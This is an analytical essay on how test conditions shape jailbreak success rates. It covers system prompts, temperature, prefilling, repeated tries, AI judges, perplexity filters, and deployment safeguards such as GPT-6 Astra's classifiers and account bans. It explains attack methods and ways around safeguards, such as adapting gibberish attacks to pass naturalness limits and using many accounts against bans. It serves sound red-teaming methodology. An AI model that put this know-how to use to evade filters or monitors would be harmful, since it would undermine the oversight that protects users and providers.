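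When there is no information about real attacks, CVSS scores a flaw as if attackers already had a working exploit. This default is very cautious, since only 3 to 5 per cent of catalogued flaws have known exploits, by the implementation guide's estimate. Customers can lower the score once they have evidence that nobody is exploiting the flaw. Many people skip these adjustments and treat the base score as a measure of risk, a misuse that FIRST tried to correct in version 3.1. People can make the same mistake with a jailbreak rate measured on a bare model, because it also leaves out the conditions in which people use the model.

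### Evaluated configurations and the case of Windows NT

CVSS deals with known flaws. Governments that buy software also want assurance about flaws nobody has found, so many rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The developer writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and what the developer assumes about its surroundings. A laboratory then tests the product in one or more exact set-ups, known as evaluated configurations, and the result applies only to those set-ups.

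Under the Common Criteria, evaluators also score an attack's *attack potential* by adding points for the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it requires, the attacker's knowledge of the product, and the difficulty of getting access to it. In the general table of the version 3.1 evaluation manual, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to two weeks (2), with easy access (1) and only public information and standard equipment (0 each), scores 9. That falls in the lowest band, Basic, and a product open to such an attack fails even the least demanding level. If the expert also needed restricted design documents (3 more points), the attack would score 12, and the product could still pass as resistant to Basic attackers. The evaluators would record the flaw as a residual vulnerability.

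Adding points for inside knowledge is compatible with Kerckhoffs's advice that designers should not rely on a secret they would probably lose. An evaluator estimates how much effort an attack takes today, including the effort of obtaining confidential documents. The estimate goes out of date when the documents leak.

One version of Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, earned its government security rating only because the evaluators left the network unplugged, though computer people often tell this story about Windows NT in general. According to Microsoft's security guide for Windows NT 4.0, the US government rated version 3.5 at a level called C2 in July 1995, on stand-alone machines of three models. The rating came from the Orange Book, an older American standard, not from the Common Criteria. A British evaluation of version 3.51 covered some networking functions but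 excluded the underlying network protocols. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) reports that version 4.0 passed at C2 in December 1999, both on a network and stand-alone.

The evaluated machines also differed from ordinary ones in how they could be started, which mattered more at the time. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) describes a conference demonstration in which a consultant started a Windows NT computer from a floppy disk, then read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace. Windows NT wasn't running, so it could neither block nor record the intrusion. A study commissioned by the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, concluded that Windows NT could not meet the C2 requirements because of this weakness. The National Security Agency, whose evaluators had granted the rating, said that no system could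 receive it unless the hardware prevented people from starting it that way. Microsoft's head of certification explained the apparent contradiction by saying that the two Compaq computers in the evaluation had disabled floppy drives.

Microsoft considered the floppy disk attack a matter of physical security, for system administrators to handle. This sounds like a hatchway argument, since somebody who can open a computer can also walk off with its disk. It is weaker than it looks because C2 is supposed to keep users of the same computer out of each other's files, and those users are allowed to sit at the keyboard. The floppy disk let them read everyone's files, which ordinary use of the machine did not.

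The rating was accurate for the evaluated machines, but the agency planned to install Windows NT on every system attached to a 6,500-node network. Its chief information officer had approved the plan, was unaware of the study's conclusions, and said the agency relied on the National Security Agency for such questions. The rating gave false comfort because it covered neither the network nor, probably, most of the floppy drives. Security experts said at the time that users of C2 systems rarely took such cumbersome precautions.

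Official documents did warn against reading a rating this way. Microsoft's support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explains that evaluation applies to a product, whereas certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware, software and surroundings. No operating system was ever "C2 certified", although the press and Microsoft's own staff used the word loosely. The British government's *Certified Product List* told buyers that extra networking might expose weaknesses absent from the certified configuration.

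Evaluations were also slow. Microsoft submitted Windows NT in 1991 and waited about four years for the first rating, and it acknowledged in its guide that keeping every version evaluated was almost impossible. Buyers therefore had to choose between an outdated evaluated version and a current unevaluated one.

### Accepted reasons to attack a weakened target

Security researchers sometimes weaken a target on purpose, and their colleagues accept the results. This practice is most established in cryptography. Many ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same basic operation, called a round, with different parts of the key. When researchers can't break the full cipher, they attack a version with fewer rounds. The cipher's security margin is the full number of rounds minus the most that anyone can break.

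When NIST chose a new US encryption standard in 2000, the best published attacks reached 7 of the 10 rounds of one candidate, Rijndael, with its shortest key, and about 9 of the 32 rounds of another, Serpent. NIST judged Serpent's security margin to be high and Rijndael's to be adequate, and chose Rijndael partly for its speed on many kinds of hardware. The seven-round attack was useful in that decision without anyone having to claim that it threatened people's messages.

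Reduced-round attacks can also give early warning. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method that broke an 8-round version of DES, the older American standard, in minutes on a personal computer. It was also faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 of the real cipher's 16 rounds. Two years later they extended the method to all 16 rounds, although the attacker would have needed to get about 140 trillion chosen blocks of text encrypted under the victim's key. A much cruder attack broke DES in practice in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key by trying one after another.

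The practice works because readers can see the margin. A paper on a seven-round attack normally gives that number in its title or summary, and readers know how many rounds the full cipher has. The early KataGo results were similar, with visits in place of rounds, but the label "near-superhuman" obscured the margin. A margin also holds only against the attacks that people have tried, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

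In an assumed-breach test, a company weakens the target differently, by giving the red team an ordinary employee's account or laptop and asking how far an intruder could get from there. Somebody in a large company will eventually click on a bad link, so making the team break in first would waste much of its time. The test instead shows whether the next layer of defence works, for example whether anyone notices the intruder before they reach the payroll system.

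An assumed-breach test passes the hatchway rule if the team ends up with more access than it had at the start. Going from an employee's laptop to the payroll system counts, as does going from administrator of one machine to administrator of the whole network. The team also has to report where it started. Otherwise, a reader might conclude that an outsider can empty the payroll account, when the test skipped the outsider's hardest step, getting in. The same approach suits AI systems if, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, their designs don't depend on perfectly secure models. To check such a design, a red team has to assume that the model has failed and see what the rest of the system does.

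### The same argument in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers were arguing about realistic attackers well before chatbots became popular. Much of their early work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Researchers usually find these by computing the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the output. Computing it normally requires the model's weights.

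In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues thought that many papers on adversarial examples had no convincing attacker in mind. They argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should offer at least one good example of a real situation that fits those rules, and they called even a rough outline of one "the bare minimum". A vandal who wants to fool a self-driving car, for example, could cover a stop sign or knock it over, and so has no need to alter it almost invisibly, which was a popular justification for this research at the time. Gilmer and colleagues preferred work that starts from real situations, but left room for hypothetical future threats.

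In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2019) were concerned about weak tests of defences. They wanted every proposed defence to come with a threat model stating the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and to be tested with new attacks designed against it. Following Kerckhoffs, they assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A commercial model's weights don't meet the first condition well, because a company can't easily replace them after a leak.

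Carlini and colleagues also accepted reasons for attacking a model that don't depend on a likely attacker. A researcher may want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, or how far machine perception still falls short of human perception. For those purposes, researchers can assume unlimited access in order to measure the model, much as cryptographers attack reduced-round versions of a cipher to measure its strength. This is compatible with the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, who directed their demand at work that presents itself as security research.

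Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, writing with people from industry, state the practical objection in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in a real attack. The latter paper adds that earlier reviews of adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic, ignored how modern models keep changing after deployment.

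*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradient attacks are especially poorly suited to these detectors. An outsider can't see the deployed model's gradients or query the model. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. For example, sending more packets also changes the number of bytes and the length of the connection. This conclusion is convenient for the paper, because it makes elaborate protection against gradient attacks look like a waste of money and the paper's own minimal approach look better. Still, the points about access are sound for this kind of system.

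A finding that nobody has caught attackers using gradients is weaker evidence than it may seem. Victims see the input that fooled their system but rarely learn how the attacker produced it. Attackers may also have avoided gradients only because easier methods still worked, in which case they could start using gradients once defenders block those methods.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers another reply. An attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, keep whichever helped most, and repeat. The paper assumes that this is essentially its own gradient attack with guessing in place of calculation. If so, a successful gradient attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how many guesses a real attacker would need or whether the system would allow that many. This matters because gradients save a great deal of guessing. A failed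 gradient attack is more reassuring, because an attacker who has to guess will usually do worse. There are exceptions, since some defences make the gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool, and Carlini and colleagues therefore advised testers to try attacks without gradients as well.

Sinha and colleagues bring this argument to AI red-teaming. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the AI model or the ordinary software around it. Security teams therefore fix the easy weaknesses before looking for sophisticated ones. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a system built from secure parts can be insecure, and that suitable controls can make a system secure even when its parts aren't. So a good or bad result for the model alone doesn't settle whether the product is safe.

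Sinha and colleagues' proposal would make many red-team results easier to interpret, but teams that apply it too literally may miss attacks that a new model makes possible for the first time, because threat profiles built from past incidents favour attacks that have already happened. They therefore accept speculative threat models, provided the models are thorough and realistic and the team follows them closely during the test. For example, a red team could test whether a new model would help an amateur attack a power station, even if no amateur has ever tried. It would still have to specify what the amateur knows, which version of the model they can reach, and how long they will keep trying.

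## How far do test settings determine a jailbreak's success rate?

Two teams sent the same 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, without using a jailbreak. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, turned off the randomness in the model's answers, and none of the requests succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each request 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, and half of the requests succeeded at least once. The teams also used different AI models to judge the answers.

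Most measurements of this kind come from small open-weight models, because researchers can change one setting on them and keep the rest fixed. These measurements show which settings matter and how large the effects can get, but the effects on a current commercial model may be larger or smaller.

### The system prompt

Park and colleagues built jailbreaks against models that had no special system prompt, then reused them unchanged after adding one. Each added prompt described one of five personalities, such as an agreeable or a conscientious one, and had nothing to do with safety. In 18 of 21 model-attack pairs, at least one personality raised the success rate. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2 per cent to 58 per cent when the prompt described a conscientious character. The success rate of another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54 per cent to 2 per cent under the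 personality that reduced it most.

How a personality prompt affected the success rate depended on the attack and the prompt's wording. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious prompt raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points and a second's by 4, but did not change a third's. On Llama 2 13B, an attack succeeded on 14 per cent of requests without a system prompt and on 6 per cent with the agreeable personality. Across ten paraphrases of the agreeable description, it succeeded on 18 per cent on average.

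Few businesses would give their chatbot a neurotic personality, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection that people use to set up chatbots. The same attack's success rate ranged from 4 per cent with a prompt for a performance engineer to 64 per cent with one for a philosophy tutor. Picking the highest of 15 results always exaggerates the effect somewhat, and a difference of a few points means little with only 50 requests, but a rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

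System prompts that developers write for safety can lower a jailbreak's success rate. In *RAID* (2025), one existing attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 50 per cent of the time with a basic system prompt and 20 per cent with a more complex one. The real system prompt may make a model easier or harder to attack than a blank one, so a blank prompt is not a cautious default for testing. The pharmacy chain would need to repeat the test with its own system prompt before relying on a published jailbreak rate.

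### Temperature and random seeds

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model changes its response when a request is repeated, using 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Four small models answered each request with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge marked every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed between seeds on 5 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and on 24 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling about 90 per cent of the time.

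Much of the instability came from requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict. This was true of 89 per cent of copyright requests but none of the 15 about self-harm. Testing each request only once is therefore less misleading for the plainly dangerous requests that worry red teams most.

A higher temperature does not always make a model more compliant. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1, possibly because the answers had become less coherent. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

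Raising the temperature can increase the success rate over repeated attempts without changing the rate for a single attempt. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. The success rate is 20 per cent, however many times each request is tried. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20 per cent chance on each try, the rate for a single attempt is still 20 per cent, but almost every request will succeed within 49 tries. An earlier paper attributed an increase in models' vulnerability to particular sampling settings, but much of the increase came from repeated attempts.

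Claude Haiku 5.5 is one of several models with a restricted temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. However, a note from November 2026 still describes requests that change it on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The start of the reply

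Some providers have let developers prefill the model's reply, which means writing its first words and having the model continue. Developers used prefilling for harmless purposes, such as getting answers in a fixed format, but it also appeals to attackers because a reply that starts by agreeing to a request is more likely to go on to fulfill it. Many automated attacks instead search for odd strings of text that make an agreeable opening likely.

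How much an attacker gains from controlling the opening of a model's reply can depend on the system prompt. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran an attack of this indirect kind on ten models. It succeeded on 46 per cent of requests to Gemma 7B and on between 82 and 98 per cent for the other nine. Gemma soon became likely to produce the opening the attack was aiming for, but then often refused straight after it. These refusals occurred only when Gemma had a system prompt written for safety.

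Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its recent models. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer's post by ProAndMax, dates the change to Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that both models reject prefilled replies, and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. A model can ignore an instruction about how to begin its reply, but prefilling fixed the opening words in advance. A success rate that depends on prefilling therefore doesn't apply to any deployed configuration of Fable 5.1. It can still apply to an open-weight model, since anyone who runs one controls all the text the model continues from.

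Even two customers using the same model on the same day may not be able to run the same attacks. On Claude Fable 5.1 and several other models, Anthropic prevents new accounts from editing the system prompt, tools or earlier messages around the model's recorded reasoning mid-conversation. For Fable 5.1, "new" means opened on or after 31 August 2026. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic extended this restriction to every account. The restriction was meant to stop competitors from copying Anthropic's models, but it also affects any jailbreak that rewrites the conversation so far. On Fable 5.1, such an attack might work from a red team's old account and fail from an attacker's new one.

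### Versions, copies and hosts

Developers often release several versions of a model under similar names, and a newer version is not always harder to attack. The strongest attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested succeeded on 63 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B and 96 per cent to the later Llama 3.1 8B, under the same restrictions. Two versions can also have similar success rates in one test and different rates in another. Park and colleagues found that, without a system prompt, one attack succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Llama 3 8B and 90 per cent to Llama 3.1 8B. With the personality prompts, its success rate ranged from 72 to 84 per cent on the older model and from 38 to 86 per cent on the newer one.

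Researchers may also have access to model versions that customers don't. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, so ordinary requests to them return an error, but researchers can apply for continued access. A paper can therefore report an accurate success rate for a model that customers can no longer use. The result helps track progress between versions, as long as readers know which snapshot it describes.

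The company hosting the model can change the configuration too. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, still lets Claude Fable 5.2 use an older tool for controlling a computer, while requests that use the tool fail on every other platform. Hosts and hobbyists may also run compressed copies of open-weight models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Park and colleagues list compression among the settings that make up a deployment but kept it fixed in their experiments.

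Larsen's results are a reason not to assume that copies of a model behave identically. At temperature 0 a model should choose the top-scoring word every time, yet 5 to 12 per cent of requests still got different verdicts from run to run. Larsen attributes this partly to an inconsistent judge and partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips. If rounding can change the response to a borderline request from refusal to compliance, compression or a different host's hardware may do so too. Testing a few dozen requests would not show whether a copy is weaker overall or only fails on different requests.

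### The number of tries

Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one try has no effect on the next. The chance that all of *k* tries fail is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
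| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each try independently succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 0.7/*p* tries, or about 70 tries at 1 per cent and 700 at 0.1 per cent.

The formula applies to one request at a time and can give the wrong result if a tester enters an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If a model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the other 99, its average is 1 per cent, but 100 tries at each request will still succeed on only one of them, not the 63 that the formula predicts. Similarly, the 50 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues measured after 100 tries could mean that every request had about a 0.7 per cent chance per try, or that half of the requests had a much higher chance and the rest had none. Only the number of successes on each request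 would distinguish the two cases.

Attempts can also depend on one another. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating a prompt helps little. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every attempt. But an attacker who loses the account after ten attempts can't make a hundred.

Because repeating a plain request is so effective, a jailbreak needs to outperform repetition. One large study tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per request, but sent the plain request only once for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that study's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times without any jailbreak. This succeeded on 83 per cent of the requests. The study's best jailbreak had succeeded on 88 per cent with the same model, and most of the others on less than 60 per cent.

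That comparison is rough, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and a temperature of 2, far above ordinary settings. The original study had also already recorded a 31 per cent success rate for plain requests on the first try. Even so, the result means that anyone claiming a jailbreak adds something should have to show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

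An attacker can also make repeated attempts by using different versions of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches a model a simple cipher and then makes the harmful request in that cipher. Against Mistral 7B, the best version succeeded on 81 per cent of requests and the average version on 16 per cent, but each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one version. Maple and colleagues want researchers to report all three figures so that readers can see how typical the best result is and how many requests the best version misses.

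This would be an improvement, but the extra figures need careful interpretation. The average depends on which versions the testers included, and a sensible attacker would soon drop the useless ones. The combined figure allows 36 tries at each request, while the figure for the best single version allows only one. The most successful version against Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so its cipher disguised nothing. Sending Mistral the same requests in plain English would show how much of the 81 per cent is due to the attack.

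Changing how many answers an attack may collect per request can reverse a ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues on another small model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request could collect up to 25 answers per request and succeeded on 64 per cent of requests. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story could collect only one answer and succeeded on 32 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, the story attack rose to 66 per cent and the rewording attack fell to 16 per cent. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

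### The judge

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged. The simplest automatic method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a classifier and with an AI model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One attack they tested translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96 per cent of requests under the phrase search, 63 per cent under the classifier and 3 per cent under the AI model. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the AI model. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

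A stricter judge is not always a better one. The same classifier gave the science-fiction attack no successes at all, while the AI model gave it 37 per cent. To find out which is right, researchers need people to label the answers. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 by hand and recorded how often several AI judges missed a real success or counted a false one. If the true success rate is *a*, the judge recognises a share *h* of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share *f* of failures, then the rate it will report on average is

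*h* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

Applying this formula to three of the judges gives very different rates for the same attack.

| Judge | Real successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% | Reported rate if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 18% | 4% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B with JailbreakBench's instructions | 42% | 3% | 31% | 4% |
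| Llama 3 70B with Boreiko and colleagues' instructions | 6% | 10% | 52% | 12% |

The last judge is the most accurate of the three when half the attacks work, but when only 2 per cent work, about five in six of the successes it reports are false. Few attacks work on well-protected models, so a judge's false alarms matter most for these models, which are the ones developers most want to measure accurately.

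Repeated tries make judge errors a bigger problem, because each answer is another chance for a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 4 per cent of harmless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will find a false success on 98 per cent of requests after 100 answers each. This may partly explain the results when Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same plain requests 100 times. The phrase search counted a success on every request, and the AI model on 50 per cent. One of the researchers read the answers and, without fixed criteria, estimated about 42 per cent. Some of the answers that the automatic judges wrongly counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

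The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24 per cent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

The same uncertainty affects larger benchmarks. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points, but in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* they raised it by only 7.6. The systems may have become better at detecting attacks or failed to decode the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to decode the disguised answers. If a model gave a safe answer only because it could not decode an attack, a more capable successor might decode it and comply.

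### What must match before two rates can be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. A doctor would not prefer a new drug just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparing an attack given 392 tries with one given a single try has the same flaw.

Their argument has two conditions. The first is that the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. Readers can check this only if each study defines what counts as success, the kinds of request it is meant to cover, the attacker's resources, and how it combines repeated tries into one result. Park and colleagues' 0 per cent and Nguyen and colleagues' 50 per cent do not meet this condition for comparing safety, because the first rate is based on a single answer and the second on the best of 100.

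The second condition is that each test must measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, the requests must be harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, one supposedly forbidden request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked that study's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. The study had concluded that models were especially vulnerable in this category, but the high success rate may just mean that the models answered reasonable questions.

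Success rates are also hard to compare across harm categories, because nobody has calibrated the requests to be equally subtle. A model may do worse on hate speech than on fraud only because the hate-speech requests were subtler. The comparison would make more sense if both sets came from real users' requests, since the rates would then show which harm occurs more often in practice.

Running both tests in the same way doesn't satisfy the second condition, because the same judge can make different mistakes on each model. It may also misjudge the gibberish that models produce under some attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each attack. Two tests can also differ and still be comparable. For example, a study of toxic speech in Canada would need separate tools for English and French, but could apply one definition to both.

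### Limiting attacks to natural text

Boreiko and colleagues tried to compare attacks fairly by giving them all the same threat model. An earlier version of their paper was titled *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Under this model, the attacker sends one message and reads one reply, and can't prefill the reply, remove the system prompt or change the format of the conversation. The message must also resemble ordinary text, which rules out much of the gibberish that automated attacks produce. The researchers also count the computation each attack needs.

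To measure how natural a message is, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. These counts give the probability *P* of each token following the one before it. For a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the *perplexity* is

(1/*P*₁ × 1/*P*₂ × … × 1/*P*₇)^(1/7)

Rarer pairs get higher scores. The message fails if any stretch scores above about 38,000, a limit that lets through 99.9 per cent of ordinary text.

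The two attacks that rely most on gibberish, PRS and GCG, almost never got through in their original form. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted every attack to the limit, for example by restricting it to replacement words that would pass. This restored most of the lost success, averaged over ten models.

| Attack | Success rate without the limit | Success rate after adapting to the limit |
|---|---|---|
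| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS did far better than PAIR even when PRS was restricted to more natural text. PAIR, which has another AI model reword the request in fluent English, had looked like the more realistic attack. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date. But as with the patched KataGo, a test that stopped when the original attacks failed would have made the models look safer than they were.

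Stricter limits stop more attacks but also block more ordinary messages. When the researchers lowered the limit so that only 95 per cent of ordinary text would pass, it was hard for PRS to succeed on more than a quarter of requests to Llama 2 7B. A real service using this limit would reject one ordinary message in 20. Even the lenient limit blocked 69 per cent of requests in Finnish and 29 per cent in German, against 0.3 per cent in English, because the word counts came from a mainly English collection. A threat model based on the lenient limit would therefore wrongly exclude many attackers who write in Finnish.

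A small computation budget may also distort comparisons between defences. On Llama 2 7B, PRS needed about one and a half times as much computation to get past the word-pair limit as it did with no limit. When the target model scored how natural the text was, PRS succeeded just as often but needed about four and a half times more computation than under the word-pair limit. A tester with a small budget might have given up and concluded that the second defence was stronger.

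### Is every setting a customer can choose a realistic one?

Red-teamers can justify testing unusual settings when the provider offers them to any customer and the attacker being modeled uses the API. Such an attacker can raise the temperature, write a strange system prompt and ask 1,000 times. They need only one combination that works and have no reason to prefer a normal one. Counting such results also fits the CVSS rule that a rare configuration counts if it is reasonable.

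The reply is weaker when the customer and the attacker are different people. Someone attacking the pharmacy's assistant can't change its system prompt or temperature but can ask the same question repeatedly, so the test should allow repeated tries but not use an unusual temperature.

A setting may be available but rarely used. The philosophy-tutor prompt is real, and a school that adopts it should worry about the 64 per cent figure. But averaging that figure with those for the other 14 role prompts would not give the risk to a typical user, because nobody has counted how many people use each prompt. To estimate that risk, testers would need to weight the settings by actual use. They don't need weights to find the worst case, but they should report how many settings they searched before finding it.

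## Does an attack on a bare model work on the deployed system?

Most published jailbreak rates, including those of Park, Nguyen and their colleagues, come from models tested on their own. The same attack can succeed much less often against a product with filters and account controls. Sometimes it succeeds more often, because a product may give the model a browser, an inbox or other tools that it lacked in the test.

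### The safeguards around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection against misuse.

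The model itself may refuse a harmful request. If it starts to answer and the use is higher-risk, small classifiers check its activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. When the activations resemble the pattern that comes before harmful content, the system pauses the reply while another check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes anything relevant to a slower AI model, which blocks high-risk answers.

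When an account triggers these monitors too often, OpenAI sends it to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, or ban it. It can also switch on a stricter version of the model's trained refusals for accounts it considers risky. The configuration an attacker faces can therefore become harder to break during the attack.

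OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive configuration through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. On a set of defensive tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Someone who steals a Daybreak Blue account faces much weaker safeguards than someone who signs up for a standard account, and OpenAI includes stolen accounts of this kind in its threat model.

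OpenAI also measured how often its models refuse a fixed set of jailbreak prompts when the production safeguards are off.

| Type of request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Reading the first row to mean that the public could get dangerous biological help from Sol 94 per cent of the time would overstate the risk, because users also had to get past Sol's filters and OpenAI's attacker models had designed the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier models. Astra's high figures also need care, since prompts that worked on older models may be a poor guide to how Astra would handle attacks designed for it. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's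 training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days before the release, presents the same cybersecurity figure as progress in the model's own refusals. It doesn't mention that the production safeguards were off, so a reader could easily take the figure for the performance of the whole product.

No fixed correction converts a bare-model result into a deployed one, because the same safeguard can help one model much more than another. OpenAI tested its models as agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user before acting. Users get this policy by default. It cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra.

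### What closing accounts does to the odds

Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak on the pharmacy chain's website to try to get help with forging prescriptions. The model refuses 40 per cent of the attempts, the filter blocks the harmful answer in another 57 per cent, and 3 per cent succeed. A red team that tested the bare model would have reported a success rate of 60 per cent, because there would have been no filter to block the 57 per cent.

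A 3 per cent success rate is enough for an attacker who can try as often as they like. By the formula for repeated tries, they have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 23 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 100.

Now suppose the chain closes an account the third time the filter catches it. Refusals don't count towards the limit, so only the other 60 per cent of attempts matter. Of those, one in 20 succeeds (3 out of 60) and the filter catches the rest. The account closes without a success only if the filter catches the first three, so the chance of at least one success is

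1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

An account lasts a little over five attempts on average, but the attacker can open more accounts, and each new account raises the overall chance of success.

| Accounts used | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 95% |

The attacker needs about seven accounts on average, so the protection now depends on how hard it is to open that many. If the chain asks only for an email address, closing accounts will barely slow the attacker down. If it checks a prescription record or an identity document, the attacker may give up. For this reason, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends more research on detecting one person behind many accounts. It also argues that a realistic attack on a closed model should assume a limited number of queries, because the company can ban the user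 or fix the weakness.

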